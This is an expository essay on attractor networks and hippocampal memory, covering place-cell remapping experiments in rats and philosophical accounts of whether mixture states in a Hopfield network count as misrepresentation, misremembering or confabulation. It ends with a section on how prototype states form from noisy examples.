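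On the seventh day, these rats explored octagons between the two shapes, in mixed order. The ratio of neighbouring sides ran from 1:7, which is nearly square, through 2:6 and 3:5 to 4:4, which is a regular octagon. Wills and colleagues recorded place cells in CA1 and scored how closely each cell's firing in an octagon resembled its firing in the square:

similarity to square = (r_IS − r_SC) / (r_SS − r_SC).

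Here r_IS is the average correlation between the firing pattern in the octagon and the patterns in the square, r_SC is the average correlation between square and circle sessions, and r_SS is the average correlation between different square sessions. A score of 1 means that the cell fired in the octagon as it did in the square, and 0 means that its firing differed from the square pattern as much as its firing in the circle did. For example, if r_SS is 0.8, r_SC is 0.1 and r_IS is 0.7, the score is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

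Of 33 cells, 28 switched abruptly from their square pattern to their circle pattern instead of changing gradually with the shape of the box. In the rat with the most recorded cells, 17 cells had different patterns in the two shapes, and almost all switched between the 2:6 and 3:5 octagons. If each cell had switched independently at one of the five steps from square to circle, the chance of all 17 switching at the same step would be 0.2 to the power of 16, or less than one in 100 billion.

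The square and the 2:6 octagon are different boxes but produced nearly the same map, so comparing them comes close to changing the cue while the network's state stays the same. On the stored-pattern reading, the map in the octagon represents the square the rat remembers, while on the cue reading it represents the octagon the rat is in, but as the square. Wills and colleagues describe memories as attractor states, which suggests the stored-pattern reading, but their measurements fit both.

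When the rats explored the octagons a second time, two rats switched maps at a different point. One of them used its square map in the 1:7 and 2:6 octagons the first time and its circle map in both the second time. Again the cells switched together. So the shape of the box alone did not determine the map. Something in the rat had changed between the two series, perhaps what it had stored, though the researchers did not control this.

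### Whether the switch shows an attractor

An abrupt switch does not by itself show that a network is settling. Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, list three signs of an attractor. The system stays within a small set of its possible states, it returns to that set after a disturbance, and the states last without an input that favours one over another. Wills and colleagues provide good evidence of the first. Their experiment could not test the third, because the walls of the box were in view throughout.

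Wills and colleagues have some evidence of movement toward a settled state. In the rat with 17 remapped cells, firing in the 1:7 and 2:6 octagons was already closer to the square pattern than to the circle pattern in the first ten seconds, and grew closer over the next two minutes. They call this change surprisingly slow. The rat with the next most cells showed a similar trend that was not statistically significant, so the evidence for slow settling comes mainly from one animal. In *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum* (2026), one of the researchers still regards the study as a classic demonstration of Marr's and Hopfield's ideas.

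### Why a similar experiment found gradual change

In *Progressive Transformation of Hippocampal Neuronal Representations in "Morphed" Environments* (2005), Leutgeb, Leutgeb and colleagues also changed a familiar square into a familiar circle in steps. Activity in both CA3 and CA1 changed gradually, with different cells changing at different points. CA3 activity also showed hysteresis, meaning that it depended partly on the shapes the rat had been in before.

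Sanders, Wilson and Gershman (2020) compare the two experiments in *Hippocampal remapping as hidden state inference*. They doubt that the contrast between an abrupt and a gradual curve is reliable, because Leutgeb and colleagues' measurements from repeated visits to the same shape varied by half as much as the whole range from square to circle. They see a clearer difference in the maps for the square and the circle themselves. Wills and colleagues' rats had almost entirely separate maps for the two shapes, partly because the researchers excluded animals that did not, whereas Leutgeb and colleagues' rats had maps that overlapped.

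The order of testing was one possible cause, since Leutgeb and colleagues presented the shapes in sequence and Wills and colleagues mixed the order. But researchers in the Moser laboratory, where Leutgeb and colleagues had worked, later tried to replicate the Wills experiment exactly, including the mixed order, and the maps again separated only in part. Sanders and colleagues therefore consider differences in training a more likely cause, including details that neither laboratory reported.

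Training can change the maps. In an earlier experiment, rats alternated between a square and a circle day after day. Their maps of the two were similar at first and diverged only after long experience. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing what is stored while keeping the cue the same. The state changed, as it does when one removes A from the eight-unit network.

Theorists disagree about what training changes. *Place Cell Rate Remapping by CA3 Recurrent Collaterals* (2014) explains the results with an attractor network, whose activity changes gradually with the input if its stored patterns overlap, but switches abruptly if they have nothing in common. On this explanation, the same kind of network could produce both experiments' results by storing different memories.

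To explain the results, Sanders and colleagues propose that each map corresponds to a hidden state, roughly a kind of situation the animal might be in. In their account, the hippocampus activates a map in proportion to the animal's belief in its hidden state, meaning the probability of that state given what the animal observes. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to how likely the observation would be in that state, multiplied by how likely the state was beforehand.

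The earlier example of a noisy cue, whose original value was equally likely to be +1 or −1, shows how this can produce both abrupt and gradual change. Let +1 now stand for a circle, −1 for a square and x for the shape of the present box, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise the animal expects. The probability that the box is the circle is then

1 / (1 + e^(−2x/σ²)).

At x = 0.1, just on the circle's side of the midpoint, this is about 0.90 if σ is 0.3 and 0.55 if σ is 1. An animal with precise expectations would change maps almost at once, while one with loose expectations would change gradually. Neither result requires a network that settles. In the full model by Sanders and colleagues, the animal also has to work out how many hidden states there are. They predict that a single laboratory could get both results by testing rats early and late in the same training.

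Unlike the attractor explanation, the model of Sanders and colleagues specifies what the map represents. If a map expresses a belief about which environment the animal is in, it is about the present, as on the cue reading, and a rat that uses its square map in an octagon may be mistaken. Yet the model is meant to explain the same recordings that Wills and colleagues describe in terms of memory.

### When familiar cues conflict

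Recording only a network's output cannot show whether the network completed a pattern or received it complete. Neunuebel and Knierim (2014), in *CA3 retrieves coherent representations from degraded input*, therefore recorded from CA3 and the dentate gyrus at the same time. Knierim and Neunuebel (2016), in *Tracking the flow of hippocampal computation*, combined these results with recordings from other areas.

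The rats ran clockwise around a circular track for food. Each quarter of the track had its own texture, and six large cues hung on a curtain around it. After many days of training, the researchers turned the track one way and the curtain cues the other, so that the two sets were misaligned by 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees. They then compared the rats' neural activity in these layouts with their activity in the familiar one.

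| Area | Cues it followed | Similarity to activity on the familiar layout |
|---|---|---|
| Medial entorhinal cortex | Curtain | Fell steadily as the conflict grew |
| Lateral entorhinal cortex | Track, weakly | Low at every angle |
| Dentate gyrus | Mainly the track, in the few cells that kept their pattern | High at 45 degrees, then almost none |
| CA3 | Track | Clear at every angle, falling slowly |
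| CA1 | Some cells the track, others the curtain | Split between the two |

CA3's activity followed the track, even though its strong input, from the medial entorhinal cortex, followed the curtain. The only inputs that carried information about the track were weak or badly disrupted. Knierim and Neunuebel conclude that CA3 completed a familiar pattern from poor input. This is better evidence of completion than an abrupt switch in CA1, because it compares the network's output with its input. *Selective inhibition in CA3* (2025) supports part of this account with a computer model. In 105 trials that varied the similarity of two inputs, the model's dentate gyrus began to separate them sharply once they differed by more than about 0.2 on the researchers' scale.

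Knierim and Neunuebel model CA3 as a ring of cells, one for each position on the track. Cells for neighbouring positions excite each other and inhibit the rest, so activity settles into a single bump. Unlike the eight-unit network, the ring has a settled state for every position. The weak track signal is enough to place the bump, and inhibition then suppresses most of the activity that the curtain cues would produce elsewhere.

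The rat could see the curtain and feel the track, so the conflict was between two cues that were both present and familiar. On the cue reading, CA3 represents where the rat is now, correctly relative to the track but incorrectly relative to the room. On the stored-pattern reading, it represents the familiar layout, in which the track and curtain agreed.

The split in CA1 suggests how looking at a consumer might help settle what CA3's activity represents. CA1 receives signals from both CA3 and the entorhinal cortex, and several theorists have proposed that it compares them, using CA3's activity as a signal of what the animal expects from memory and entorhinal activity as a signal of what is present. If CA1 does use CA3's activity that way, a consumer-based theory would favour the stored-pattern reading for CA3. Knierim and Neunuebel say that their analyses did not demonstrate such a comparison.

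### Flickering between two maps

In the experiments with boxes and tracks, the cues stayed the same throughout a session. Karel Jezek and colleagues (2011) changed them during a session. *Associative Memory Storage and Retrieval* (2011) describes how they trained rats for several days in two boxes that differed only in their lighting, until CA3 had unrelated maps for the two boxes. They then put a rat in one box and abruptly switched the lights to those of the other, which they called teleportation.

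CA3 flickered briefly between the maps for the old and new lighting, then settled on the new one, without passing through a series of intermediate maps. It could switch maps from one theta cycle to the next. A theta cycle is one beat of a hippocampal rhythm and lasts roughly an eighth of a second. *Theta‐paced flickering between place‐cell maps in the hippocampus* (2017), which reanalyses the data, counts a cycle as a flicker only if its activity has a significantly low correlation with the map for the current lighting and a significantly high one with the other map.

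A later experiment, *Retrieval of spatial representation on network level in hippocampal CA3* (2019), used the same method with six rats in boxes 60 cm across, switching the lights after the rat had explored for 40 to 60 seconds. It reports mixtures of the two stored patterns during retrieval, so the maps do not always replace each other cleanly. *Context-independent expression of spatial code in hippocampus* (2022), which also used this method, found that CA3 briefly expressed the map of the absent box even when the lights had not just changed. This became more common after repeated teleportations, and the absent box's map tended to appear later in the theta cycle than the present one's.

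During a flicker, CA3's activity matches a stored map that does not fit the current lighting. This is an error about where the rat is under the cue reading, but accurate recall of the other box under the stored-pattern reading. The absent box's map is harder to explain under the cue reading when it appears in steady light, because nothing in the present input favours it. A defender of that reading could call it a random error. But the rat might instead be recalling the other box, and then it would be wrong to judge the map against the rat's present surroundings. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what the rest of the brain does with the map during that eighth of a second.

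### From activity to use

Steemers, Vicente-Grabovetsky and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Attractor Dynamics Predict Memory-Based Decision Making*, looked for such a link in people. Over two days, 20 participants learned where four objects belonged in each of two virtual worlds, A and F, which had different mountains in the background. Then, in a brain scanner, they placed the objects from memory in A, in F and in four new worlds that blended the two backgrounds. World B was 80% A and 20% F, C was 60% A and 40% F, and so on. The researchers did not tell the participants about the blends or give feedback.

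For each placement, the researchers measured the distance D_A from the object's location in A and the distance D_F from its location in F. The ratio D_A/(D_A + D_F) is 0 if the person put the object at its location in A and 1 if they put it at its location in F. An S-shaped curve fit this ratio better than a straight line did, and for 15 of the 20 participants the steepest change came between C and D. But 16 other people who only compared pictures of the backgrounds saw them as changing evenly.

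Activity patterns in the hippocampus followed a similar S-shaped curve, while those in visual cortex changed evenly with the background. Participants whose placements switched more sharply also had a sharper switch in hippocampal activity. Within a trial, the straight line fitted hippocampal activity better for about the first five seconds and the S-shaped curve fitted better after nine seconds, which suggests the pattern took time to form. However, participants' confidence changed evenly with the blend in most cases. Their brains had therefore kept information about how clear the cue was, which a settled state in the classical network loses.

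These results link hippocampal activity to what people do, which the recordings from rats in boxes did not. They are still correlations, and brain scans cannot pick out individual place cells. Steemers and colleagues consider another explanation, that people noticed which world the background resembled more and then chose to recall that one. They reply that this would not predict the change within a trial, but a decision that took several seconds might. *Attractor networks* (Rolls, 2010) explains both memory and decision making with the same kind of network, so even clear evidence of an attractor would not show which process it supported.

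Another human study found no such switch. According to *Decoding information in the human hippocampus*, researchers trained a program to distinguish two learned scenes using hippocampal activity, then tested it on 50% blends. It did no better than chance, although it should have succeeded if the hippocampus had treated each blend as one scene or the other. Steemers and colleagues suggest that the learned scenes have to be distinct enough for a switch to appear, which would also fit the results from rats.

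Experiments on mice provide stronger evidence that the stored connections in CA3 affect behaviour. *Memory, modelling and Marr* describes mice whose CA3 cells lacked a receptor needed for strengthening connections. These mice could find a hidden platform in a pool of water when all the landmarks were present, but did poorly when only one remained. The researchers had changed CA3's ability to store patterns, and this affected behaviour when the cue was incomplete.

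None of these experiments changed the consumer while keeping the hippocampal state the same. This may be hard to do in an animal, because giving it a new use for a map can change the map. Sanders and colleagues describe rats in an open space that either searched at random for food or ran between four fixed spots. The place cells' firing depended more on running direction in the second task, although the surroundings were the same.

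Even an experiment that avoided this problem would leave open what the map represents. Recordings can show what a map tracks and interventions can show what acts on it, but a map can track several things at once. When someone in world C puts an object where it belonged in A, their hippocampal pattern carries information about both the world they learned and the background now in front of them, and both help explain the placement. The placement cannot be scored as right or wrong, because the object never had a location in C. The same placement, with the same activity behind it, would have been correct if the researchers had asked where the object was in the world that C most resembled, but wrong if they had hidden the object somewhere new in C and asked the person to point to it.

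## Whether a mixture state is a misrepresentation or a failed retrieval

Whether a participant in world C had misplaced an object depended on what the researchers had asked for. Similarly, whether the library network has failed to retrieve an article depends on which article the reader wanted. When the network settles into −+++−−−+, a mixture of A with the mirror images of B and C, its state differs from A at two of its eight units. If the reader wanted the article whose code is A, this is a retrieval failure. It is harder to say whether the state also misrepresents the article. To do that, it must have a content that is false of its target.

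### Content, target and error

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, explains error with the example of a chess program. To plan its moves, the program needs a description of the board as it would stand after a certain sequence. It produces a description of a different position, a stalemate, so it rejects the sequence and concedes a draw. The description's content is the position it gives, its target is the position the sequence would really lead to, and the error is the mismatch between them. The same description would be correct if the program were looking up a board with the pieces in the stalemate position.

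Cummins uses the term "intender" for a mechanism whose job is to represent a certain thing. The intender determines the target, whatever content the resulting state has. In the library, the intender is the step that supplies the fetching program with a code for the article the reader wants. Whether the network has made an error depends on what the system's design requires at that step, so it has still made one if a reader asks for the first article, gets the second and finds it more useful.

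A true statement can be an error of this kind. In another of Cummins's examples, a teacher tells a student that people recognise letters more easily inside words or pronounceable non-words than alone. The student remembers only the part about words. When an exam asks for the best description of the effect, the student chooses a statement that is true but is the wrong answer. A request for A that ends in state B is a similar error. State B is an accurate code for a real article, and its only fault is that the reader wanted a different one.

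### Four ways for a retrieval to fail

Suppose a reader wants A. The retrieval can fail in at least four ways, and the target is the same in all of them.

| Outcome | Where the network ends up | Content | Mismatch with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong memory | In B | The second article | Yes |
| Mixture | In −+++−−−+, for example | Depends on the code | Yes, if it has a content |
| Glassy state | In a state unrelated to any stored pattern | Depends on the code | Yes, if it has a content |
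| No settling | In a cycle, or wandering | None, if the program waits for a settled state | No |

Settling into the wrong memory is the clearest case of misrepresentation, since almost every theory discussed so far can give state B a content. At the other extreme, a network that never settles may produce nothing that could be wrong. If all eight units update at once, the network alternates forever between the cue −+++−−−− and ++++−−−+. A program that waits for the network to settle never receives a code, so retrieval fails without misrepresenting anything.

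But both vectors in the cycle differ from A at only one unit, while the mixture differs at two, so the network that never settles is always closer to A than the one that settles in the mixture. If the program read the state after ten updates, it would get one of these vectors as its answer, and the case would raise the same question as the mixture. So closeness to A does not decide whether a state misrepresents anything.

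### Codes and descriptions

The mixture's content depends on how the code works. The librarian chose three vectors arbitrarily and wrote down which article each one stood for. The vector −+++−−−+ is not on that list, so it stands for no article, just as an unissued telephone number is nobody's number. If the fetching program looks up the state and finds no entry, it reports that it found nothing, and it holds no false information about the article.

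The zoologist who stores descriptions of animals in the same network might instead use a code in which each unit records one feature. Suppose unit 1 is + if the animal has fur, and unit 8 is + if it lays eggs. A describes a fox, B a bat and C a seal. The mixture then describes an animal that has no fur and lays eggs, but otherwise has the features of a fox. Nobody stored this description, and perhaps no animal fits it, but it has a clear meaning and is false of the fox.

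The mixture is also false of the bat and the seal. All three stored animals have fur and none lays eggs, so the mixture is wrong about exactly the features they share. This happens because the mirror images of B and C together outweigh A at units 1 and 8.

The chess program's descriptions work like the zoologist's. Each entry encodes which piece is on a given square, so the program can describe a position that has never occurred in any game. A vector that was never stored can therefore still have content, as long as the rules of the code cover it.

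Millikan's theory of content, in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (2021), includes a related requirement. A state has content only if its consumer is designed, by natural selection or by learning, to read states of that kind. Millikan's example is the dance by which a honeybee directs others to nectar. Turning the dance by 20 degrees corresponds to turning the direction of the nectar by 20 degrees. A dance at an angle no bee has used before would still have content, because the same rule applies to it. The zoologist's mixture meets this requirement if something reads each unit as a feature, but the librarian's does not if the program accepts only the three listed codes.

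### Training, resemblance and use

Theories that base content on training give weaker grounds for assigning content to unstored states. On Ryder's account, the mixture has no template of its own. On Dretske's, a state carries the content it acquired during learning, and the network never settled into −+++−−−+ while the librarian was storing patterns. If these theories leave the mixture without content, it cannot be false. Cash warns that naming a state can prejudge what it represents, and suggests that a neutral name such as "representation #7934" would be less misleading than "kangaroo". The same caution applies to "spurious memory", a common name for mixtures that makes them sound like false memories of something.

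An unstored state can still acquire content later. If readers never get more than one unit wrong, −+++−−−+ appears only when someone wants A, so the fetching program that learns from feedback will come to pair it with shelf 12. On Shea's theory, the state could then represent a request for the first article, and it would be correct whenever it occurred.

The mixture +++−+−−−, by contrast, would not acquire a settled content. It takes the majority sign of A, B and C themselves at each unit. It differs from each of them at two units, and the network reaches it equally often from requests for each. Whichever shelf the program paired with it would be wrong two times out of three, so the program would keep changing the pairing. Two mixtures in one network, with the same energy and the same number of differences from A, can therefore differ in whether they come to represent an article.

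Cummins defends a resemblance theory, on which a representation represents whatever shares its structure and accuracy comes in degrees. On such a view, −+++−−−+ is a partly accurate representation of A, correct at six units and incorrect at two. But it also matches not-B and not-C at six units each, although the librarian stored neither, so resemblance alone does not establish that the state is about A. Cummins can reply that the reader's request establishes this by making A the target.

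Millikan objects that resemblance is too easy to find, because any object matches any other under some rule for reading it. One cannot say whether a map matches Chicago without first saying which marks correspond to which streets. The figure of six out of eight also assumes a rule, namely that each unit in the state corresponds to the same unit in A and that the same sign means the same thing in both. If a reader reversed the signs of units 1 and 8, the mixture would match A perfectly. Ordinarily nobody would read it that way, because the network's users and consumers read it differently, and that is a fact about use.

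On a consumer theory, the mixture's content depends on what uses it. The librarian could replace the exact look-up with a program that finds the nearest listed code, which here is A, and so goes to shelf 12. If the librarian designed the program to treat damaged codes this way, the mixture becomes another way of representing the first article, and it is correct when the reader wants that article, even though two of its units differ from A. If the program goes to shelf 12 because of a programming fault, the mixture may have no content, since on Millikan's theory content depends on a state's proper use and not on every use made of it.

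### How wrong, and how much it matters

Cummins would be wary of concluding that a state is correct because the program that uses it succeeds. *More about Error*, a later chapter of the same book, separates the accuracy of a representation from its effectiveness. A small error can be serious, as when someone misidentifies a poisonous mushroom, and a large one may do no harm. Treating weight as mass can give wildly wrong figures but still show which of two nearby objects has more mass. If accuracy meant effectiveness, we could not explain why it is sometimes better to accept an inaccurate representation that is easier to use.

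This distinction is useful for the zoologist. A program that only has to choose between the fox, the bat and the seal could work well with the mixture, because the mixture is closest to the fox. But the description is still wrong about fur and eggs, so a program that used it to decide where to look for the animal's eggs would make a mistake. The distinction applies less well to the librarian's arbitrary code, because its individual signs have no meaning. There, "two units wrong" measures how far the vector is from A, not how much it gets wrong about the article.

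*More about Error* also distinguishes avoidable, or unforced, errors from forced ones. A zoologist who knows about voles but mistakes one for a mouse makes an unforced error, because the zoologist could have represented the animal correctly. An error is forced when the system's code contains no correct representation of the target. For instance, a code of only three colours cannot mark the boundaries on every possible map.

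If settling into −+++−−−+ when the reader wants A is a misrepresentation, it is an unforced error, because A is also a settled state and the same cue could have led to it. If the reader wants a fourth article that the librarian never stored, every listed code is incorrect, so any answer the program accepts will be a forced error. A program that can report a failure can avoid this error, because it does not have to treat every settled state as an answer.

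A large network loaded past its storage limit is in a third situation. The vector for each stored pattern still exists, so the code can represent the right article, but the network can no longer settle near that vector. *More about Error* compares such cases to English grammar, which allows clauses to be nested without limit, although people cannot make full use of this because they lose track at a depth of about three.

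### When every step is correct

The network follows its update rule at every step on the way to the mixture, but it still ends in the wrong state. Philosophers of computation disagree about whether this is a miscomputation. On Gualtiero Piccinini's account, a computing system miscomputes when it malfunctions and so produces an output other than the one its rule requires, which the eight-unit network does not do. Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero's 2013 paper *Miscomputation* uses the term more broadly, to include mistakes in specifying and designing a system as well as faults in running it. Joe Dewhurst replied in 2014 that many of these are not miscomputations on a mechanistic account such as Piccinini's.

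We can say where the fault lies on either use of the word. If the librarian specified "return the stored code nearest to the cue", the design does not meet the specification. Adding self-connections, for instance, would have sent this cue to A. If the librarian specified only "keep updating until no unit changes", the network has done so.

A computing fault could even have produced the right answer. Suppose the network updates unit 8 first, but the unit is stuck at −1. Unit 1 then flips to +1 when it is updated, and the network reaches A. So a network can recall the right pattern by breaking its update rule when following the rule would have left it in a mixture.

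This would matter less if misrepresentation required a malfunction. Karen Neander's 1995 paper *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* comes close to this view in discussing frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things. If a frog snaps at a pellet while its visual system is working normally, Neander would say it has correctly represented something small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, a network that works normally should correctly represent whatever it normally responds to, and the mixture state would represent something like "a cue in this basin".

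But people seem to misrepresent things even when nothing in them has broken down. The full moon looks larger near the horizon to people with good eyesight, and *More about Error* counts this as an unforced error. The chapter also describes a field mouse that must recognise hawks quickly. A fast system that often mistakes crows for hawks but never misses a hawk may serve the mouse better than a slower, more accurate one. The false alarms are errors, even though the system is working in the way that makes it useful. If this is right, the mixture could be an error even without a computing fault, but the error would have to lie in the relation between the final state and its target.

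### Misremembering and confabulation

Research on human memory offers another way to classify these outcomes. Robins distinguishes misremembering, in which a person distorts information they have retained, from confabulation, in which they have retained nothing from the event they seem to remember. In one example of confabulation, researchers led people to remember being lost in a shopping mall as children when this never happened. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (Michaelian, 2016) compares the distinction to the one between an illusion, in which someone sees a real object incorrectly, and a hallucination.

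Robins's main example of misremembering is a word-list illusion that James Deese first studied in 1959. In the first experiment in *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995), people studied lists of 12 words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that were all associated with a word not on the list, in this case "sleep". When people immediately wrote down what they could remember, they included the missing word 40% of the time. In a second experiment with more lists, each of 15 words, the figure was 55%. *Norms for word lists that create false memories* (Stadler, Roediger and McDermott) tested 36 lists designed to produce the illusion and found that its strength varied greatly from list to list.

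Robins argues that people make this mistake because they remember the list, since someone who had forgotten it would have no reason to choose "sleep". We can test whether the network's mixture similarly depends on the stored patterns by subtracting one of them from the weights. Without A, the field on units 2, 3, 6 and 7 of −+++−−−+ becomes −0.25 times the unit's value, so these four units are unstable and the network leaves the state. Subtracting B or C also makes four units unstable, though a different set of four, so the mixture depends on all three patterns. If the reader wanted A, this fits Robins's description of misremembering, because the network has retained A and A helps to produce the inaccurate result.

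The mixture matches A at six of the eight units, but only four of those matches depend on A. At units 2, 3, 6 and 7, not-B and not-C disagree, so A's value decides the majority. At units 4 and 5, not-B and not-C agree with each other and would determine the majority whatever A's value was. The mixture matches A there only because all three happen to have the same sign. At units 1 and 8, not-B and not-C agree again, but their sign is opposite to A's, so the mixture is wrong. An overlap of 1/2 with a stored pattern therefore does not show how much of the match is due to that pattern.

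Michaelian argues that accuracy by luck is a problem for Robins's classification. Someone could invent a childhood event that, by coincidence, really happened. The account would be accurate but involve no retained information, and Michaelian calls this veridical confabulation. Robins's classification groups it with relearning, as when Gray told Kent about the accident.

Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, also holds that confabulations can be true, and defines them by their cause. An apparent memory is a confabulation if it does not depend in the right way on the person's past representation of the event. By this standard the mixture is not a clear case of confabulation, because the network would leave it if the librarian had not stored A. It is not a genuine memory of A either, because Bernecker allows a memory to lose detail, as when someone who saw a blue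 jay remembers only a bird, but not to become false.

The classical network cannot lose detail in this way, because every unit must be either +1 or −1. Unit 8 of the zoologist's network takes a definite value even when there is no good evidence about whether the fox lays eggs. Bernecker divides memory errors into omissions, such as forgetting, and commissions, such as false memories. A network with two-valued units cannot omit one feature and keep the others, so its partial failures all look like commissions. A continuous unit can rest at 0, midway between its two stored values, and a program could treat that as a blank. The network would then fail to retrieve the feature but would not misrepresent it.

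### How the other outcomes compare

When a request for A ends in B, that outcome does not depend on the network having retained A, and subtracting A from the weights even makes B more stable. B therefore resembles confabulation as an answer to the request, but it is a perfectly accurate memory of B, with the right history. Robins's test is whether the person retained information from the event in question, so the result here depends on whether that event is the target, A, or the content, B.

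A glassy state is further from misremembering. Its overlap with every stored pattern is close to 0, so subtracting any one pattern changes the fields very little. The state depends on the stored patterns together, but not noticeably on the one the reader wanted. *Memory, Confabulation, and Epistemic Failure* (Baysan, 2018) describes Robins's account, which has three conditions: the event occurred, the representation matches it, and the event helped to cause the representation. On that account, a state that meets none of them is a confabulation, but Baysan argues that it need not be one. A glassy state in the librarian's network supports Baysan's doubt, because a vector that represents nothing is hard to describe as a false story about the past.

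The word-list illusion also differs from a mixture in that people retrieve a word they already knew, "sleep", and are wrong only about whether it was on the list. They may have thought of it while studying and later mistaken the thought for a word they had read. Bernecker calls this kind of error misattribution, because the person assigns a memory to the wrong source. The vector −+++−−−+, by contrast, was never stored at all. The illusion therefore shows that retained information can produce a systematic error, but not that the human errors are mixture states.

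Michaelian treats remembering as a form of imagining the past. His own classification depends on whether the process that produced a representation is reliable, not on retention. An inaccurate representation is misremembering if the process is reliable and confabulation if it is not. When the eight-unit network starts from a stored pattern with one unit wrong, it reaches the right pattern only half the time, so its mixtures would be confabulations. A large, lightly loaded network nearly always recovers the right pattern, so an occasional mixture there would be misremembering, even though it formed in the same way.

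On this account, if the eight-unit network is unreliable, then even when it reaches A from a damaged copy of A, the result would be a veridical confabulation. Yet that result depends on the stored pattern just as successful recall does in a large network. For Hopfield networks, retention therefore seems to be the better test of what kind of error has occurred, while reliability is the better measure of whether to trust the next answer. A later paper, *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining*, revises the account to include failures of monitoring, in which a person does not catch their own errors, but a basic Hopfield network has no separate process that checks its answers.

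Some philosophers deny that misremembering is a failure. Bensusan (2025) explains in *When remembering gets it wrong* that De Brigard regards human memory as part of a system for thinking about what might have happened and what may happen next. Plausible reconstructions can serve that purpose without being accurate. Bensusan goes further and counts misremembering as genuine memory, since everything a person retrieves depends on several retained items and on what has happened since. This fits the network well, because its settled state depends on A, B and C, on the cue and on the order of updates. But the library can still make an error, because the reader asked for a particular article and a state produced by genuine memory can give them the wrong one.

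### When each verdict holds

The case for misrepresentation is convincing when each unit has a meaning of its own and a consumer reads the state as a description of the target. The zoologist's mixture meets both conditions if someone asks about the fox and a program outputs "no fur, lays eggs". This description is false, and the program derives it from the state by the same rule that gives true descriptions when the network reaches A. The description can be false even though nobody stored it, just as people can form false beliefs they have never had before.

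The case for a mere retrieval failure is equally convincing when the codes are arbitrary and the consumer accepts only those on its list. The librarian's program then cannot read −+++−−−+, and treating the state as a false claim about the first article does not help explain why the article did not arrive. The state matches A in six of its eight entries, but this does not make it a mostly accurate description of the article, just as a telephone number with two wrong digits does not mostly describe the person one meant to call.

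It is less clear which of these cases a brain resembles. In the experiment that switched the lights in a rat's box, CA3 showed mixtures of two stored maps during retrieval. If cells elsewhere in the brain average the positions signalled by the active place cells, such a mixture could give them a definite position, perhaps one wrong in both boxes. The brain would then have misrepresented the rat's location. If those cells instead respond only to whole maps they have learned to recognise, the same activity would not affect them until it settled into one map.

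## Unstored states that stand for a category

In the zoologist's code, the mixture +++−+−−− is the majority of A, B and C. It describes an animal that has fur and lays no eggs, which is true of the fox, the bat and the seal. On each of the other six features, it matches two of the three animals. It describes the fox no better than −+++−−−+ does, but it fits the three animals together better than any other list of eight signs.

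If the stored patterns are unrelated, a state like +++−+−−− is a by-product of storage. But if the zoologist stores records of many individual foxes, each slightly different from a typical fox, the pattern made up of the most common value of each feature can become the network's strongest settled state, even if no fox had exactly those features. This pattern is called a prototype state. Physicists call the typical pattern an archetype and the noisy versions its examples.

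### How examples merge

Suppose the designer takes a blank eight-unit network and stores the eight vectors that differ from A at one unit each, but not A itself. For any two units, six of the eight vectors match A at both, and the other two match A at only one. The weight between the two units is therefore (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2 in size, with the same sign as if A had been stored. Storing A once would have produced a weight of size 1/8, so the eight vectors produce the same weights as storing A four times.

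The only settled states are now A and its mirror image. Each stored vector is unstable at the one unit where it differs from A, so a network that starts in any of them settles into A.

McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, derive a general formula. Let p be the chance that noise flips any given unit of an example. The average value of that unit across the examples is then 1 − 2p times its value in the archetype. A weight depends on the product of two units, so this factor enters twice. The examples strengthen the archetype as much as

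(number of examples) × (1 − 2p)²

exact copies would. For 100 examples with p = 0.2, this is 100 × 0.36 = 36.

| Chance p that a unit flips | Overlap of an example with the archetype | Strength from 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

(For the eight vectors around A the formula gives 4.5 instead of 4, because it assumes that units flip independently, and each of these vectors has exactly one flip.)

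The examples usually become unstable. Consider one of the 100 examples at p = 0.2, and a unit where it differs from the archetype. The example's own contribution to the weights pushes the unit toward the example's value with a force of 1. The other 99 examples each overlap with this example by about 0.36, and together they push the unit toward the archetype's value with a force of about 99 × 0.36 × 0.6, or 21. The unit therefore flips to the archetype's value, as do the other units where the example differs from the archetype.

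Other stored patterns interfere with the archetype as they do with any memory. McAlister and colleagues use an estimate in which the interference on each unit has a typical size of √(K/N), where K is the total number of stored patterns. In one experiment, they stored examples of a single archetype in 250 units along with as many as 1,000 random patterns. With 1,000 random patterns, the network stores at least four patterns per unit, far above the limit of 0.138. The network most often settled far from the archetype when there were few examples, but with enough examples it settled at or very near the archetype from almost every noisy starting state. Under the formula, this is possible because a strength of 36 is about 17 times the typical interference.

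Adding examples does not help if there are too many archetypes, because the examples of each archetype also add to the interference with the others. At 0.05 archetypes per unit, McAlister and colleagues found strong prototype states even when the examples were very noisy. At 0.5 per unit they found none, however many examples they stored. In theory, the limit is again about 0.138, but in archetypes per unit.

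### From lost examples to unseen ones

Fontanari (1990), in *Generalization in a Hopfield network*, calculated the smallest number of examples a network needs before it starts to represent the concepts behind them, and showed that mixture states play a crucial role in this. Miranda (1991), in *Generalization in the Hopfield model*, also found a critical number of examples in simulations, beyond which the error fell as a power of the number of examples.

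In *The emergence of a concept in shallow neural networks*, Agliari, Alemanno and colleagues (2021) worked out the stages in between. They stored the same number of blurred examples of each archetype, as if the network had seen many photographs of one German Shepherd and as many of each of several other dogs. With few examples, each has its own low point in the energy. Once the number of examples passes a first threshold, these low points move toward the archetype. Past a second threshold, the basins of all the examples of one archetype merge into a single basin with the archetype at the bottom. The noisier the examples, the more are required. The first threshold was the same for a restricted Boltzmann machine, a related network with a second layer of units, although the researchers told that machine which archetype each example came from and gave the Hopfield network no labels.

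Examples can also share parts without sharing one archetype. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2023) examines patterns built from a common set of hidden features. Each feature is a random vector of +1s and −1s, and each example is made by taking a weighted sum of features and keeping only the sign of each entry. With enough examples, the features themselves become settled states, although the network stores only the combinations.

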